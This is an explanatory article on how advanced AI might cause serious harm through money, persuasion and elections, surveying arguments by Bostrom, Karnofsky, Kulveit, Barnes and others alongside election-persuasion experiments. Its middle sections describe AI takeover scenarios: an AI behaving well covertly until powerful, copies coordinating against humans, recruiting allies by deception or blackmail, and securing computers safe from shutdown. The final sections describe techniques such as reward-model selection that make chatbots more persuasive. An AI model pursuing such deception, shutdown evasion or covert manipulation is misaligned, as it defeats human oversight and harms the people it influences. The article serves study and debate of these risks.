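# How advanced AI could cause serious harm through markets, elections and human decisions, without physical force

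## What non-physical leverage is and what is claimed about it

Non-physical leverage is the power to change events through money, information or persuasion, without a machine acting directly on matter. Central bankers and newspaper owners have a great deal of it. Some researchers claim that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, or people using one, could do serious harm by these means alone, and that people might not notice until it was too late to repair the damage.

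An early public version of the claim appeared in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of a Hollywood film to argue that people were not taking AI seriously enough. They wrote that one could imagine the technology "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders", and developing weapons that people could not even understand.

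They argued that machines could surpass human intelligence, because no physical law stops particles from computing better than they do in a brain. A machine able to improve its own design, they added, might quickly overtake humans. They did not explain how a machine would come to trade, or what it would tell a leader. They also complained that little serious research went on outside a few non-profit institutes. Three of the four advised one of the institutes they named, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*.

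The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Holden Karnofsky have since argued more fully for the claim, and a version of the worry has entered regulation. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models lists four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. These are harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

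### Three channels

A channel is a route by which influence works, and the three channels are financial, political and informational. Ordinary people use all of them. A trader who sells heavily in a thinly traded share pushes its price down, and the company's bank may then refuse to lend to it. A campaigner who persuades a few thousand people in a close district to vote, or to stay at home, can change who writes the law. An adviser who chooses which options a minister sees, and in what order, may settle the matter before the minister has thought about it. Influence through one channel can also have effects in another, as when a false rumour about a bank leads customers to withdraw their money.

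In every case, somebody else does the physical part. The trader may cause the company's factory to close without ever going near it. A program that persuades a dam's operator to open the gates is therefore using non-physical leverage, but a program that opens them by remote command is not, because a machine is acting on matter.

AI agents may carry a greater risk of manipulation than chatbots, according to a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by actions such as sending messages or placing trades. The report's glossary adds that it works with little or no human oversight. The report's reason for concern is that a chatbot influences the people who open a conversation with it, while an agent can also research a target, buy things and approach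 third parties. It suggests that an agent could blackmail its target or order presents for them.

### Three claims in one

The claim about AI bundles together sufficiency, invisibility and irreversibility, and each of these can be true or false without the others.

Sufficiency is the claim that influence alone can do serious harm. Whether it can depends on what counts as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out the safety strategy of the AI company Google DeepMind, reserves "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. Most people would call a fraud that empties a thousand savings accounts serious, but it falls far short of that threshold. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), also from Google DeepMind, notes that low-level harm to individuals may add up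 to large-scale harm to a society. Proof that AI can swindle people is therefore some evidence for sufficiency, but it leaves open whether influence alone can do harm on a larger scale.

Invisibility means that the influence can go unnoticed while it works. There are some reasons to expect this of conversational AI in particular. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can adjust its approach to each reply, that long interactions leave room for persuasion in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of the conversations. Bengio and colleagues tabulate an experiment that gives the idea some support. In it, 1,506 people wrote about social media with AI suggestions that leaned one way. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias.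 Even if the target doesn't notice the influence, a regulator, a rival campaign or the company that runs the AI may notice it, so the delay that matters is the time until someone able to act finds out.

Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it once people notice it, or if undoing it is far harder than preventing it would have been. How reversible the harm is varies a lot between channels. For example, an exchange can sometimes cancel a set of bad trades the same day, but a country can rarely rerun an election.

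Evidence for one part of the strong claim does not establish the others. A market crash that follows a false headline may be large and obvious, and over by the afternoon. A slant in a chatbot's answers may go unnoticed for years but influence hardly anybody. If a lie decides an election, journalists may expose it within a week, but the winner still serves the full term. The strong claim requires an influence to be large, hard to notice and hard to reverse in the same episode, because if any one of these is missing, people may still be able to notice the problem, stop it and repair the damage. The three properties are related, though, because the longer an influence goes unnoticed, the more decisions people make that depend on it, and the more there is to undo.

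### Where the harm comes from

Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. That gives two sources of harm: people who use AI for bad ends, and an AI that pursues a goal of its own. Researchers now commonly add a third, in which many systems interact and produce a result that no one intended. A fraud ring that writes its messages with a chatbot is an example of the first, as is a party that floods a district with false stories. An agent that is told to earn a return, and finds that misleading customers earns more, is an example of the second, because it is pursuing a goal its makers did not want. A hundred trading programs that all sell because the others are selling are an example of the third, and there may be no one to blame for the result.

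The names differ between classifications. Shah and colleagues speak of misuse, misalignment and structural risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses nearly the same division, with "systemic" in place of "structural". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, rogue AIs, competitive races between developers, and accidents caused by poor safety practice inside organisations.

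The definition refers to an AI's "own goal", but it doesn't require the AI to have an inner life. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that training has left in the model and cases where the model doesn't try to hide what it does. They treat mistakes, where the system had no indication that its output would do damage, as a separate category, and judge them much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. That judgement looks weaker for markets than for most settings, because many firms may run similar systems and make the same mistake at the same time.

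The source of a harm determines who could prevent it. A developer can shut out a fraudster by restricting access, and can train and monitor a model that has picked up a bad goal. Neither measure does much about harm that a hundred well-behaved trading programs cause together, which requires new rules or institutions. Real cases will often mix these sources, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's systems. Slattery and colleagues, cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, analyzed more than 1,600 documented AI risks and found many that fit no single category.

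The source of the goal also limits what evidence can prove. If a chatbot changes people's minds in an experiment, the result is relevant to both misuse and misalignment, because people are equally vulnerable to persuasion whoever chose the goal. Most such experiments don't show whether an AI would choose that goal unprompted, because the researchers supplied it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's belief or behaviour by communication. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. They distinguish it from coercion, which pressures people with incentives they cannot resist, such as a threat to their safety, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of people's circumstances. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which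 exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by exploiting someone's guilt.

Manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence in practice. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This disagreement affects developers because they have to define manipulation before they can monitor a model for it.

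Readers can partly assess the claim about serious harm without settling the dispute, because rational persuasion can also lead to harm. A person may accept excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An adviser who states only true facts but leaves out the awkward ones can cause harm in a similar way.

Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's capacity to decide, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's belief or behaviour changes in a way that goes against their interests. The researchers measured process harm by counting how often a model used manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by recording what participants then believed and did. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their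 success, so counting manipulative messages in a company's logs is an unreliable way to estimate how many people they influenced.

### How to read an effect

Most experiments on persuasion report their results in percentage points, which can mean two things. The first is a difference in average ratings. In an invented example, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Those who talk to an AI move from 50 to 62 on average, while a control group, which gets no persuasive treatment or a neutral one, moves from 50 to 53, perhaps because answering the question twice made them think. The effect is the difference between the groups at the end, 9 percentage points. The second is a difference in the share of people who act. If 20% of the control group and 26% of the treated group sign a petition, the effect is 6 percentage points, although signatures have risen by 30%.

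An average shift of 9 points on a belief scale does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, say from 60 to 69, without anyone voting differently, or a tenth of the participants may have moved nearly the whole length of the scale. But even a small effect on the share of people who act can decide a close contest.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, then either held a conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side, or turned over a set of information cards that also leaned to one side. They then gave a final rating and faced choices involving real money. The comparison therefore measures the effect of conversation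 beyond that of one-sided reading, and the measured effect would probably have been larger if the control group had read nothing.

Comparing AI with human persuaders can change how alarming a result looks. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda written by people shifted it by 23. In another, on trivia questions, conversation with an AI shifted beliefs by 17 points, while conversation with a human shifted them by only 9. The propaganda result therefore looks less alarming than the trivia result, even though the AI's effect was larger. Many experiments have no human comparison, so they can show that the AI persuades but not whether it adds to what people could already do.

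### What each kind of evidence can establish

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven, with good field data for some risks and only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. Each kind of evidence supports different conclusions. A theoretical argument can show that a route to harm is coherent and what conditions it requires, but not how often it occurs. A controlled experiment can establish cause and effect for particular people and a particular system, but not that the effect survives outside the experiment, where a persuader has to pay to reach an audience, rivals argue back, and people lose more by being wrong. Simulations, such as an artificial market of AI traders, let researchers watch interactions that no one would risk for real, though the results hold only as far as the simulated market resembles an actual one. Case reports prove that something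 has happened at least once, often in useful detail, but leave its frequency unknown. Field observation, for instance of an election, gives a sense of scale, but researchers seldom have an identical election without AI for comparison. Usage records, the logs of what people ask AI systems and what the systems do, cover enormous numbers of conversations but usually omit what the person decides after logging off.

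The claim that AI influence can be invisible is hard to test with several of these methods. Case reports and field studies include only episodes that somebody detected, so a low count of covert AI influence may mean that it is rare or that investigators are bad at finding it. Experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers know who received the treatment.

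## Arguments that influence alone could cause catastrophe, and the objections

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe through influence, so the claim that this could happen rests on argument. Some writers imagine one AI, or a great many, using money and persuasion to take control of the world. Others think that people could lose control without any takeover, because institutions stop needing them, or that a government could use AI to keep its citizens' beliefs from changing. In several of these scenarios influence leads to violence, and an argument in which persuasion leads to bioweapons doesn't show that persuasion alone could cause a catastrophe.

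### One ability buys the others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers, but only when an AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization in that area, so being able to out-argue any single politician would not be enough.

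An AI would not need all six at the start, because it could use some to get others. If it were good enough at AI research, it could build itself social skills. If it could manipulate people, it could talk them into giving it money or releasing it from their control, and the money would pay for programmers, computers and laboratories. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI could become much more intelligent than people, perhaps by improving its own design.
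2. Its intelligence would give it at least one superpower, such as social manipulation or economic productivity.
3. It could use that superpower to acquire the rest.
4. It could do so covertly, by behaving well until it no longer needed to.
5. It could then take control of the world against any opposition.

The argument depends most on premise 2. Anyone who accepts that an AI could outdo the whole of civilization at persuasion will easily believe that it could persuade somebody to fund it. It is harder to show that a clever machine could become that persuasive.

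The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed this step in a review of the book. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared, without bringing such power. A supercomputer might therefore have little control over people, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but little control over what the mouse does.

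One member of the reading group pointed out that early humans spread over the planet and chimpanzees never did, so humans had some advantage long before modern technology. Another conceded that intelligence alone doesn't bring extreme power, and credited language, writing and accumulated technology instead, but added that an AI could learn all of these. This last point has become stronger since 2014, because developers now train language models on a large share of what people have written. But such learning only brings an AI level with what civilization already knows, and premise 2 requires it to pull well ahead.

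Premise 3 has its own difficulty, which is easiest to see in finance. Trading is an obvious way for a program without a body to make money. One member of the group feared an AI that amassed trillions of dollars, compared with the billions that hedge funds amass. Another answered that the world would permanently close its stock markets before letting a single trader dominate them like that. Trading on that scale also becomes less profitable long before any government steps in. A very large trader drives prices up when it buys and down when it sells. Other traders then notice the pattern and copy it or bet against it, so each further dollar is harder to make than the last.

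This makes it unlikely that an AI could trade its way to owning most of the world. But it may not need to, since a few billion dollars would be enough to hire a great many people, and hedge funds already earn that much by trading. Closing the exchanges to stop it would also do serious financial harm.

Bostrom's scenario also includes force. The AI prepares covertly, then moves to a phase he calls overt implementation, which may begin with killing the humans who could oppose it. Technology research is on his list partly because it would supply military force. Anyone adapting the scenario to rely only on money and persuasion would have to explain how the AI keeps control without weapons while its opponents still have armies.

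### Many AIs of ordinary ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous without superpowers if there were enough copies of it. He imagines an AI that can do about as much as a person working remotely from a computer.

He starts from the fact that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time, so the developer could use its training computers to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age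 population. The copies could earn money as software engineers or traders and rent computers to run more copies.

People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need some that nobody would switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they would recruit human allies by deception, by blackmail, or by sincere promises of good treatment after a takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. From outside, the operation might look like a few people running a trading business. His argument has these steps:

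1. Developers build an AI that can do more or less any work a person can do remotely.
2. They run hundreds of millions of copies, or the AIs arrange this themselves.
3. The copies coordinate with one another against humans.
4. They earn money and recruit people, and so obtain computers and property that are safe from shutdown.
5. They use these to develop or seize enough weapons to overpower humanity.

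Karnofsky assumes premise 3 and leaves the question of why AIs would do such a thing to other essays. The fourth premise is the important one for whether influence alone is enough to cause catastrophe, because it is where AIs without bodies gain some control over the physical world using only money and talk. It is also one of the more believable steps. Human criminals already rent servers and set up companies through front men, so AIs would not need a new kind of persuasion to do the same.

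Karnofsky intends Premise 5 to be about physical force. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he says he doesn't mean "subtly manipulate us". He adds that if propaganda, misinformation or mass unemployment were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working on ways to help people in poor countries. In his view, civilization has come through world wars and drastic changes in how people communicate without coming very close to collapse. He is a prominent advocate of the idea that AI could destroy civilization, but he doesn't think AI's effects on public opinion would destroy it.

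The obvious objection is that other people will have AI too. A bank's systems could trace suspicious payments, a government's could search for hidden servers, and a rival company's could compete for the same trading profits. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the AIs on every side had goals that differ from people's and were willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans.

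That reply depends on premise 3. If even a modest share of the AIs work faithfully for their owners, the conspirators have to hide from opponents that are as fast as they are and may be as numerous. But copies of one model share any flaws left by its training, so a conspiracy among them is less far-fetched than one among 300 million people.

Karnofsky argues that running only a few AIs would not remove the danger either, because one that escaped could copy itself onto rented or hacked computers and face little competition. He expects warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning.

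### Losing control without a takeover

Bostrom's and Karnofsky's arguments both depend on some AI turning against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if every AI does what its owner asks.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has accounted for about 60% of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers to fund them, officials to carry out their policies, and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

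Kulveit and colleagues set out their case in six claims, which reduce to five:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot do without human labour and thought.
2. AI will take over much of that labour and thought, because firms and states that use it will outcompete those that don't.
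3. People will then lose the influence they had because others needed them, and their votes and purchases will count for less.
4. The systems cannot be relied on to correct one another, because power in one can buy power in the next.
5. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends heavily on the second half of premise 1. If votes, laws and property rights keep institutions in line, people could lose their jobs and still keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people does more to keep them in line than it appears to, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it absent. Their closest real example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens. Such a government can use the money to keep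 the elite and the army loyal, and has less reason to listen to anybody else.

Norway fits this theory poorly, because it has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. It is harder to know whether they could survive if the population's work and taxes were no longer needed, because no existing country is in that position.

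Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to object that states, markets and culture will keep each other in check. They reply that the links between them work in both directions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence policy and public attitudes. They also argue that fixing a problem in one of these systems can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their work, those people come to depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue.

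The harm in this argument never has to become physical. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people may be richer than they are today, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in how society is run. They count this as an enormous loss of human potential. Some readers would think the gains worth the loss of control, so the case for calling it a catastrophe depends partly on how much one values self-government.

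Absolute disempowerment is plainly a catastrophe. In this scenario, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, or a state with automated police stops responding to what its citizens want. People could go hungry because of high prices, without any machine attacking them. However, an economy can run without people only if machines can farm, repair and build. As long as AI cannot do physical work, the people who do it keep some bargaining power. The extreme version of the argument therefore depends on robots, though they need not be hostile.

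### Whether institutions would adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of society that all three arguments share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest effects will take decades. They point out that factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now two years old, though the argument depends more on how long people take to reorganise work around a new tool than on how much they use it in any one year.

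Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they deny that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and build in automatic stops. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they make the same point by describing a long causal chain between an AI's abilities and its effects on society, with many places where people can intervene.

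This directly challenges Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI gets from ability to power with hardly anybody in the way. It is less clear that it challenges Kulveit and colleagues, who already describe a gradual process. If AI takes 40 years to spread, people have longer to respond, but firms may still find at each stage that they do better with fewer humans involved. The people Narayanan and Kapoor expect to intervene are mostly voters, regulators and employees, and Kulveit and colleagues expect all three groups to lose influence.

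Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses will keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was careful, leads the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

The disagreement is about whether human oversight will remain profitable, and the answer may differ between industries. A car crash is visible, and the company usually pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that social media turned out differently from cars and aviation. Influence on opinion is more like social media than driving, because the damage is spread thinly over many people and seldom appears in the company's accounts. Driving, their best example of adaptation, may therefore be a poor guide to the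 harms of influence.

A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, acknowledges that many readers find the earlier account useful on the economy but remain unconvinced about safety. In response, it argues for resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society. It argues that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

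### Persuasion tools in human hands

A government or movement that wanted to control what people believe would not need an AI with goals of its own, or an economy without workers. It would need a tool that persuades. The researcher Beth Barnes examined this possibility in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, at a time when GPT-3 was the model to beat. The argument goes like this:

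1. AI will let a government, company or movement hold long, personal conversations with millions of people at once.
2. Over months, such conversations can shape beliefs far more than advertisements or speeches do.
3. Beliefs that people acquire this way will be harder to dislodge and easier to pass on intact, which favours the movements that spread themselves most aggressively.
4. The result could be a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or a society of sealed-off camps that cannot cooperate or correct their mistakes.

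Premise 2 is the most doubtful, and Barnes herself gives much of the evidence against it. Evolution would have selected against people who were easy to manipulate, so it would be surprising if a stranger could change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. Canvassing and similar efforts in American politics appear to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The CIA had little success with MKUltra, its Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, despite having few scruples. Barnes mentions a review that found measurable effects of propaganda, but these were typically a percentage point or two of the vote.

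Barnes replies that nearly all of this evidence concerns brief contact. The propaganda in that review often amounted to a few minutes of television a week. A canvasser gets a few minutes on a doorstep, whereas an AI companion or assistant might get an hour or more every day. She thinks a charismatic, opinionated spouse is a better comparison. This is reasonable, but she admits that good data on how far partners change each other's views are hard to find. Premise 2 therefore rests on a plausible analogy, while most of the measured evidence either counts against it or concerns something else.

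Limited attention is a further obstacle. A campaign can afford only so many canvassers, and AI removes that limit almost entirely, but it doesn't give listeners any more time. A million more messages will mostly compete for the same few minutes. Barnes therefore concentrates on companions, tutors and assistants, which people would choose to spend time with for other reasons. An assistant that someone already consults about recipes and tax forms doesn't have to compete for their attention the way even a well-written political message does.

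Barnes estimated the chances of building such systems, though she called her figures "very made-up numbers". She defined a successful AI companion as one that, after some months, has a 50% chance of influencing a given person's opinions as much as a charismatic partner would, with its controller choosing the opinions. She gave a 30% chance that developers could build one at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning. After that point, she thought AIs that seek power for themselves would be the greater worry. She gave a 15% chance for a more extreme system, one that people come to trust above other sources even after a warning that it may be lying.

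She takes the idea seriously partly because persuasion is easy to train. A developer can ask people whether the AI convinced them, and at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. But people's answers right after a conversation may not match what they believe a month later, and they are even less reliable as a sign of what people will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They complain that participants in the usual tests have little or nothing to lose. For example, researchers ask whether someone now believes a claim, or will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. An AI could therefore beat human persuaders in many experiments without refuting this prediction.

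Even if the prediction is correct, a society may still be vulnerable. A citizen who accepts a slanted account of a distant war, or votes for a party because of it, may suffer almost no personal harm from the mistake. Much of politics is like this, so a faction could gain a lot of support without persuading anyone to act obviously against their interests.

Rival persuaders are a more serious problem for the argument. If every party and company has the same tools, their efforts may largely cancel out, as rival advertising campaigns often do. Barnes worries that rival persuaders would instead harden people's existing loyalties, with parents and movements keeping their children and members away from any AI but their own. The objection is weakest where one government controls both the AI and the alternatives to it. Even there, Barnes allows that the state's propaganda might be so heavy-handed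 that people would laugh at it, or repeat it in public without believing it.

A commenter on Barnes's essay thought she had focused too much on exotic companions. In the commenter's scenario, one censor with AI assistants does work that once took hundreds or thousands of people, and each hour of propaganda shifts its audience's views twice as much as before. No single conversation has to be remarkable. This scenario does not depend on premise 2, because it only requires methods that governments already use to become cheaper and somewhat better. It also requires someone in power who can block replies, so the danger is mainly to countries that already have censorship or are close to it.

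The final harm here is partly non-physical, because a population that can no longer change its views or replace its rulers has suffered a great loss even if nobody has used force. In practice a dictatorship also relies on police and prisons, but people can staff those without help from machines. Barnes treated persuasion as an indirect threat to humanity's survival, because a society that decides badly is more likely to mishandle other dangerous technologies. She judged that persuasion, taken as a separate problem, was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AIs with the wrong goals. She also guessed that about a quarter of catastrophes caused by such AIs would involve society-wide persuasion.

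### How many AI researchers share the worry

Most AI researchers say they are concerned about manipulation, but far fewer rank it among the worst dangers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a PYMNTS article on the results, 79% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion, and 86% had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about misinformation such as deepfakes.

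In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from several countries each picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. Disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralization of power (23.5%). Loss of consensus reality, meaning the loss of a shared picture of the facts, was chosen by 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so influence ranks well above average, but more than three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three.

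Both results can be true of the same people, because they can call a problem serious without having to say what matters more. Non-experts share the worry. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares people who work on AI with the general public, also finds inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns.

None of these questions was about whether influence alone could cause a catastrophe. A researcher who fears fake videos before an election may still reject Bostrom's argument. Researchers' expertise is also mainly in what the systems can do, but the premises most open to doubt are largely about how voters, companies and governments would respond.

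## Experiments on changing opinions and voting intentions

Barnes gave several reasons to doubt that a stranger could change someone's important opinions in one short conversation, and research on early AI systems gave little cause for alarm. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a study by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants and found no difference between AI and human communicators in how far they changed people's attitudes. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, and in three large sets of experiments since 2024, conversations of roughly ten minutes moved political opinions further than campaign advertising usually does. More than half of the change had disappeared a month later, and most of the rest within a year.

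### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) describes tests of chatbots as campaigners in three national elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to their choice and wrote a few sentences about it. A chatbot then used those answers to argue for one randomly assigned candidate in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. Afterwards the participants rated their preference again.

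People who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118, and found much larger effects. Under the standard instructions, the gap between Canadians who heard the case for Pierre Poilievre and those who heard the case for Mark Carney was 10.0 points. In Poland, the gap between the Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski groups was 9.9 points.

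No group in these experiments talked to a neutral chatbot, so each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If the two Canadian chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the people who talked to it by about 5 points. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot in the American experiment moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Unlike the gaps, this figure covers only people who disagreed with the chatbot, and who therefore had the most room to move.

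The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, who were 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump. In Canada, the same comparison showed gains of 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. David Rand, a senior author of the paper, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today. He added that intentions are not the same as votes. For Canada, one in ten is close to the gap between the groups that talked to opposing chatbots. Compared with people's answers before the conversation, support rose by 5 points for Carney and 7 for Poilievre, which is nearer to what one campaign could expect if its rival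 had no chatbot.

A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, did have a control group. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up 15 points more favourable than those who talked to a control chatbot. Strong supporters who heard the case against it moved about 6 points the other way. The conversations had no measurable effect on opinions about legalising cannabis. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which may be why these shifts were so much larger than the 2.9 points in the presidential race.

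Even the small American effect is large for politics. Political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, an independent commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). A New York Times report by Myers and Rosenbluth, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, described a chatbot conversation as roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement. But the conversation also took many times as long, so a campaign that has to win every minute of a voter's attention might get more from advertisements.

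Canadian and Polish chatbots instructed to avoid facts and evidence were far less persuasive. The gap between the opposed groups was about 4 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and about 2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. In Poland the researchers also tested chatbots that did not tailor their arguments to the participant. These were almost as persuasive as the standard ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

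### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of which features matter for persuasion. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Compared with this group, the chatbots shifted opinion by about 9 points on average, so this figure does measure the effect of a single persuader.

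The researchers then compared different versions of the chatbots.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most, commercial models | 0.6 |
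| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The team used a reward model, a second AI that scores what the first one writes. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o from August 2024. Anyone can download a model of that size, and many such models run on a laptop. If a company stops its own chatbot from campaigning, other people can therefore still build one that is nearly as persuasive.

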